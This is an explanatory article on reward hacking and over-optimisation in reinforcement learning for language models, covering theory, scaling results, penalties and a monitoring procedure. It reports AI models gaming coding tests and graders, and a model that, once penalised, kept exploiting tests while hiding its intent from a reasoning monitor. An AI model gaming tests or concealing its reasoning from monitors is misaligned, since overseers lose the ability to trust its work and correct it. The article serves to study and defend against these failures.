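Rescaling or reweighting a score does not help if the score itself is wrong. Learned reward models and automatic tests provide proxy rewards that misjudge some answers, and a policy trained on these rewards can learn to produce those answers. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the proxy reward but no longer raises the true objective.

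### Why early agreement is not enough

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer. Plain answers have a true reward of 0.4, careful ones 0.8 and padded ones 0.1. The proxy reward equals the true reward for plain and careful answers, but is 1.5 for padded ones. The reference model writes 60% plain answers, 39.9% careful ones and 0.1% padded ones. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward across these answers is about 0.97. A designer who reads 500 of them has a 61% chance of seeing no padded ones.

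The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β.

| β | Padded answers | KL from the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 4.66 | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 6.90 | 1.50 | 0.10 |

At first, training mostly replaces plain answers with careful ones, and both the true reward and the proxy reward rise. Once padded answers are common, the true reward falls below its starting value while the proxy keeps rising.

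Random error alone would not cause this fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among answers that score x above average on the proxy, the true reward is above average by

x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward. In this case, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's error must grow as the policy changes. For example, longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, so the model gives them higher scores even at lengths where extra text no longer helps.

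### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ as the expected returns, there are policies π and π' for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

Ties between policies are harmless. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. The table compares three policies under the true reward and two proxies that leave rooms out.

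| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy counting only the attic | Proxy counting attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that counts two rooms creates a tie but does not reverse the ranking of any of the eight possible sets of rooms.

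The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its true reward is 1.5 and its two-room proxy reward is 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. If two directions differ, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers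 the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in every direction remain possible.

Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant pass this test because they preserve the whole ranking. A learned reward model almost certainly fails it. For finite sets of policies, there are unhackable pairs that rank policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also proves a related result for simulators, where a correct reward can still rank policies wrongly because the simulated environment differs from the real one.

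Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A single reversed pair makes two rewards hackable, even if training would never come across it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, however much true reward that would earn. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the padded-answer example, the policies at β = 0.1 and 0.05 meet this definition and the one at β = 0.2 does not.

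### Abrupt changes in stronger policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often plausible proxies fail. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a similar one, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy, using PPO for the traffic and pandemic tasks, and scored the trained policies on the true reward.

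With five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended up with a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy replaced average commuting time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped cars never arrived.

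Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. Correlation across a policy's episodes shows whether the proxy scores that policy's better episodes higher, and this can remain true even as the policy's average true reward falls.

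A proxy that worked for a small policy therefore needs a new check when designers train a larger policy, train for longer or allow finer control. The results come from only a few environments, so they do not show how common sudden drops are elsewhere. In the main Riverraid test, larger networks did better on both rewards.

### The over-optimisation curve

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained a language model with PPO on each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

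Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- PPO: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation (this β is not the KL coefficient). The PPO curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero when d is e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the peak, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

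For PPO, α was nearly the same across proxy model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 with a gain of 1.79. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of 106 and raises the gain to 3.09. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

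More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the PPO curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the data. In their simplified model, the answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, and with a KL of at most K from the base policy, the gain in true reward is at most

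σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot identify a better answer than the best of those, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). Beyond a KL of about log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the data's limit by only about 37%.

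Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, so the formula still needs to be tested with PPO. In both this study and the 2022 one, the true objective is another model's score, which leaves out any gap between that score and what people want.

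### Exploited tests and graders

A policy can also exploit an automatic test used in place of a learned reward model. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model in training had learned to make coding tests pass without solving the task, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same year that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, sometimes interfered with the timing or found the answer that the grader had already computed and returned it.

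Policies can also exploit rewards for written reasoning, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes and the earlier examples of padded steps illustrated. Researchers now build such loopholes on purpose to study countermeasures. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares a model trained in an environment with a known loophole to one trained after the loophole has been closed. This separates the effect of the exploit from that of ordinary learning.

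### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but policy-gradient updates depend on those distances.

In one example, a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers, whose true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking them correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, which reverses the top two and gives a pairwise accuracy of two-thirds. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. The gradients are about −0.003, 0 and 0.003 for A, and −0.2, 0.133 and 0.067 for B. At the same small learning rate, a step with B therefore raises the true reward about 52 times as much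 as a step with A, although B would eventually lead the policy to the second-best answer.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers, averaged over prompts. They prove that when this variance is small, the training time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3). A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to learn from if its reward variance is low enough.

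The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and a method without a critic. A stronger reward model supplied the true reward, and all rewards were put on the same scale. Some proxies were trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, and others on pairs from an existing dataset. Compressing the differences in the true reward produced another proxy, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

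| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, only the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, only the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

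The perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations compare only a handful of rewards, two of them perfectly accurate by design, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than when training used it directly, and sometimes fell.

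Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another. A trainer can measure this variance before training by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy and scoring them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small differences in A's scores, but with a real reward model it would also enlarge any noise in the scores.

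### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

In the padded-answer example, a KL penalty with β = 0.2 keeps the policy near its best true reward, while β = 0.1 lets it go far past that point, so the penalty helps only if the designer finds the right strength. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not improve the gold score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

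*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where no penalty strength is safe because huge errors in the proxy, though rare, are still too likely. The paper models the proxy as the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy behaves like the reference, except that a fraction 10/t of its answers have errors above t. These answers raise its average proxy reward by at least 10. The table compares the new policy's KL divergence from the reference with the divergence for a light-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

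| t | Share of answers changed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0105 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

When the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same increase in proxy reward with less and less KL divergence by relying on rarer answers with larger errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily large.

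They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores on answers from a language model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35, so a KL penalty would easily have prevented it. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. With the padded answers, for example, the scores are bounded and the true reward still collapses.

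### Penalties on visited states

A penalty on action probabilities can also stay small when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a program opens a door at the start of a 1,000-step episode 1% of the time, and training makes it open the door every time. The KL for that choice is log 100 ≈ 4.6, or less than 0.005 per step on average. The program now spends almost all of each episode in a room it used to visit in one episode out of 100, and nobody has checked the proxy there.

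Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They use the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ μ_new² / μ_base − 1,

where μ_new and μ_base are the visit frequencies of the new and base policies. For the door, χ² is about 99.

The reason for this choice is a bound on the damage. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r > 0 be their correlation there. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise the average error by at most √χ². Therefore

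gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ] / r.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At χ² = 4, the bound for the same proxy gain is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty.

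The χ² divergence also works against the heavy-tailed trick. In the example with a tail of 1/t², it stays at about 100 as t grows, while the KL shrinks towards zero. However, designers have to estimate both the correlation and the visit frequencies. The advantage over an action penalty is also smaller for language models, because the state is the text so far and a KL penalty on whole answers already accounts for that text.

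### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their worst case. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming a reward model's scores and concluded that the transformed score should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, centres the score and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

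A centred score of 0 then gives a reward of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.982 and 8 gives 0.9997. Going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the policy gains little from the reward model's extreme scores, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. Fu and colleagues trained the language model Gemma2-2B with PPO and report that their method consistently outperformed the other transformations they tried.

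The sigmoid can change the ranking of policies, as can any nonlinear transformation. A policy that always scores 2 has an average reward of 0.88, while one that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability averages 0.75, despite its higher mean raw score of 5. Ranking the first policy higher is useful if high scores are suspect, but harmful if they are genuine. The sigmoid doesn't change the order of individual answers, so a padded answer that the proxy scores above a careful one still earns more. When most answers already score highly, their rewards cluster near 1, which lowers the reward variance and slows training.

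### Ensembles, fresh labels and early stopping

A trainer can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest score. If three models score a padded answer 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy gets only 0.2. But if all three learned from data in which longer answers were better, they may score it 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6, and taking the lowest hardly helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, according to *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024). Razin and colleagues suggest another benefit, which is that several models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score.

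Collecting new labels addresses an error that all the models share. The trainer pauses training, asks people to compare the current policy's answers, and trains a new reward model on the results. After a few padded answers lose these comparisons, the new model should score such answers lower. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their PPO curve. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gain rises by βd log k. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.79 to 4.28. This benefit is calculated rather than measured, and the formula must break down for large k because it has no upper limit.

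Designers who cannot get new labels can stop training before the proxy becomes misleading. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as directions separated by an angle, and assumes that designers know an upper limit on this angle. Training stops when increasing the proxy further could lower a possible true reward within that limit. This rule prevented a decline in the true reward in every test, but because it guards against the worst case, it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Designers with a separate measure of the true objective can usually lose less by saving checkpoints and keeping the one that scores best on that measure, then testing it on data not used to choose it.

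### A monitoring procedure

Before training, the designers set aside test questions or starting conditions and choose a measure of the true objective that never enters the reward. During training, they log the following at regular intervals:

- the held-out measure, with its margin of error
- the proxy reward on the same test cases
- each component of the reward, before any scaling or clipping
- the KL from the reference model, or another measure of how far behaviour has changed
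- the length of answers or episodes
- the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the return and 0 or less for predictions no better than a constant
- the policy's entropy and the spread of rewards among its answers to the same question.

Tracking each reward component separately helps because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out, every added bonus or penalty gives the policy something else to exploit. If only one component is raising the total, the designers know which one to investigate. Tests should be frequent, since the true reward can drop suddenly.

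The readings below are invented. Each pair gives a value at the start and end of 200 PPO updates to a language model, and the explained variance is the value at the end.

| Run | Proxy reward | Held-out success | KL | Tokens per answer | Explained variance | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 → 0.71 | 54% → 62% | 6 → 9 | 410 → 430 | 0.7 | Real progress |
| B | 0.62 → 0.88 | 54% → 41% | 6 → 31 | 410 → 960 | 0.8 | Exploitation |
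| C | 0.62 → 0.45 | 54% → 40% | 6 → 14 | 410 → 390 | −0.3 | Failing critic |
| D | 0.05 → 0.05 | 4% → 4% | 0.2 → 0.3 | 410 → 405 | 0 | Poor exploration |

In run B, the proxy and the held-out measure diverge while the critic predicts the proxy accurately, so the policy is learning well but from the wrong signal. In run C, both measures fall. The policy is not improving even on the proxy, so the designers should check the critic, the learning rate and the reward scale before they change the reward itself. In run D, almost every answer gets the same low score, so the updates have nothing to reinforce.

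A reward model whose scores have low variance can produce results like those of run D. To find the cause, the designers can sample many answers to the same questions and score them with the held-out measure. If some answers are clearly better than others but the proxy gives them all similar scores, the reward model is at fault. If none are clearly better, the policy needs easier questions, more exploration or a better starting point.

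Random variation can also look like a trend. With 400 test questions, a success rate near 54% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 13-point drop in run B is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a 4-point drop would need another test to confirm it.

When the proxy and the held-out measure diverge, the designers should read the answers whose proxy scores rose most. They can also edit those answers and rescore them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, a method that does this during training by changing either the formatting or the meaning of the policy's outputs. It flags checkpoints whose higher scores come only from exploiting the proxy. The survey warns against relying on single features such as length, because a policy that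 can no longer exploit one feature may exploit another.

Automatic detectors can help when nobody can measure the true objective often enough, but they are not yet reliable. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that flag harmful policies by how much their actions differ from those of a trusted policy. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the same detector scored 88.9% on one traffic task and 45.2% on the pandemic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

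False alarms are another difficulty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. It sets their threshold so that 5% of harmless validation examples trigger an alarm. Suppose 1% of answers exploit the reward and a probe at that threshold catches 80% of them. In 10,000 answers, it flags 80 exploits and 495 harmless answers, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct. Such a probe is more useful for choosing which answers a person should read than for penalising answers automatically.

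Penalising flagged answers also makes the detector part of the reward, so the policy may learn to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues saw this when they penalised a model for writing about its exploits in its reasoning. The model continued to exploit the tests but stopped mentioning its intentions. Designers who train against one detector therefore need another that is kept out of the reward, as the held-out measure is.
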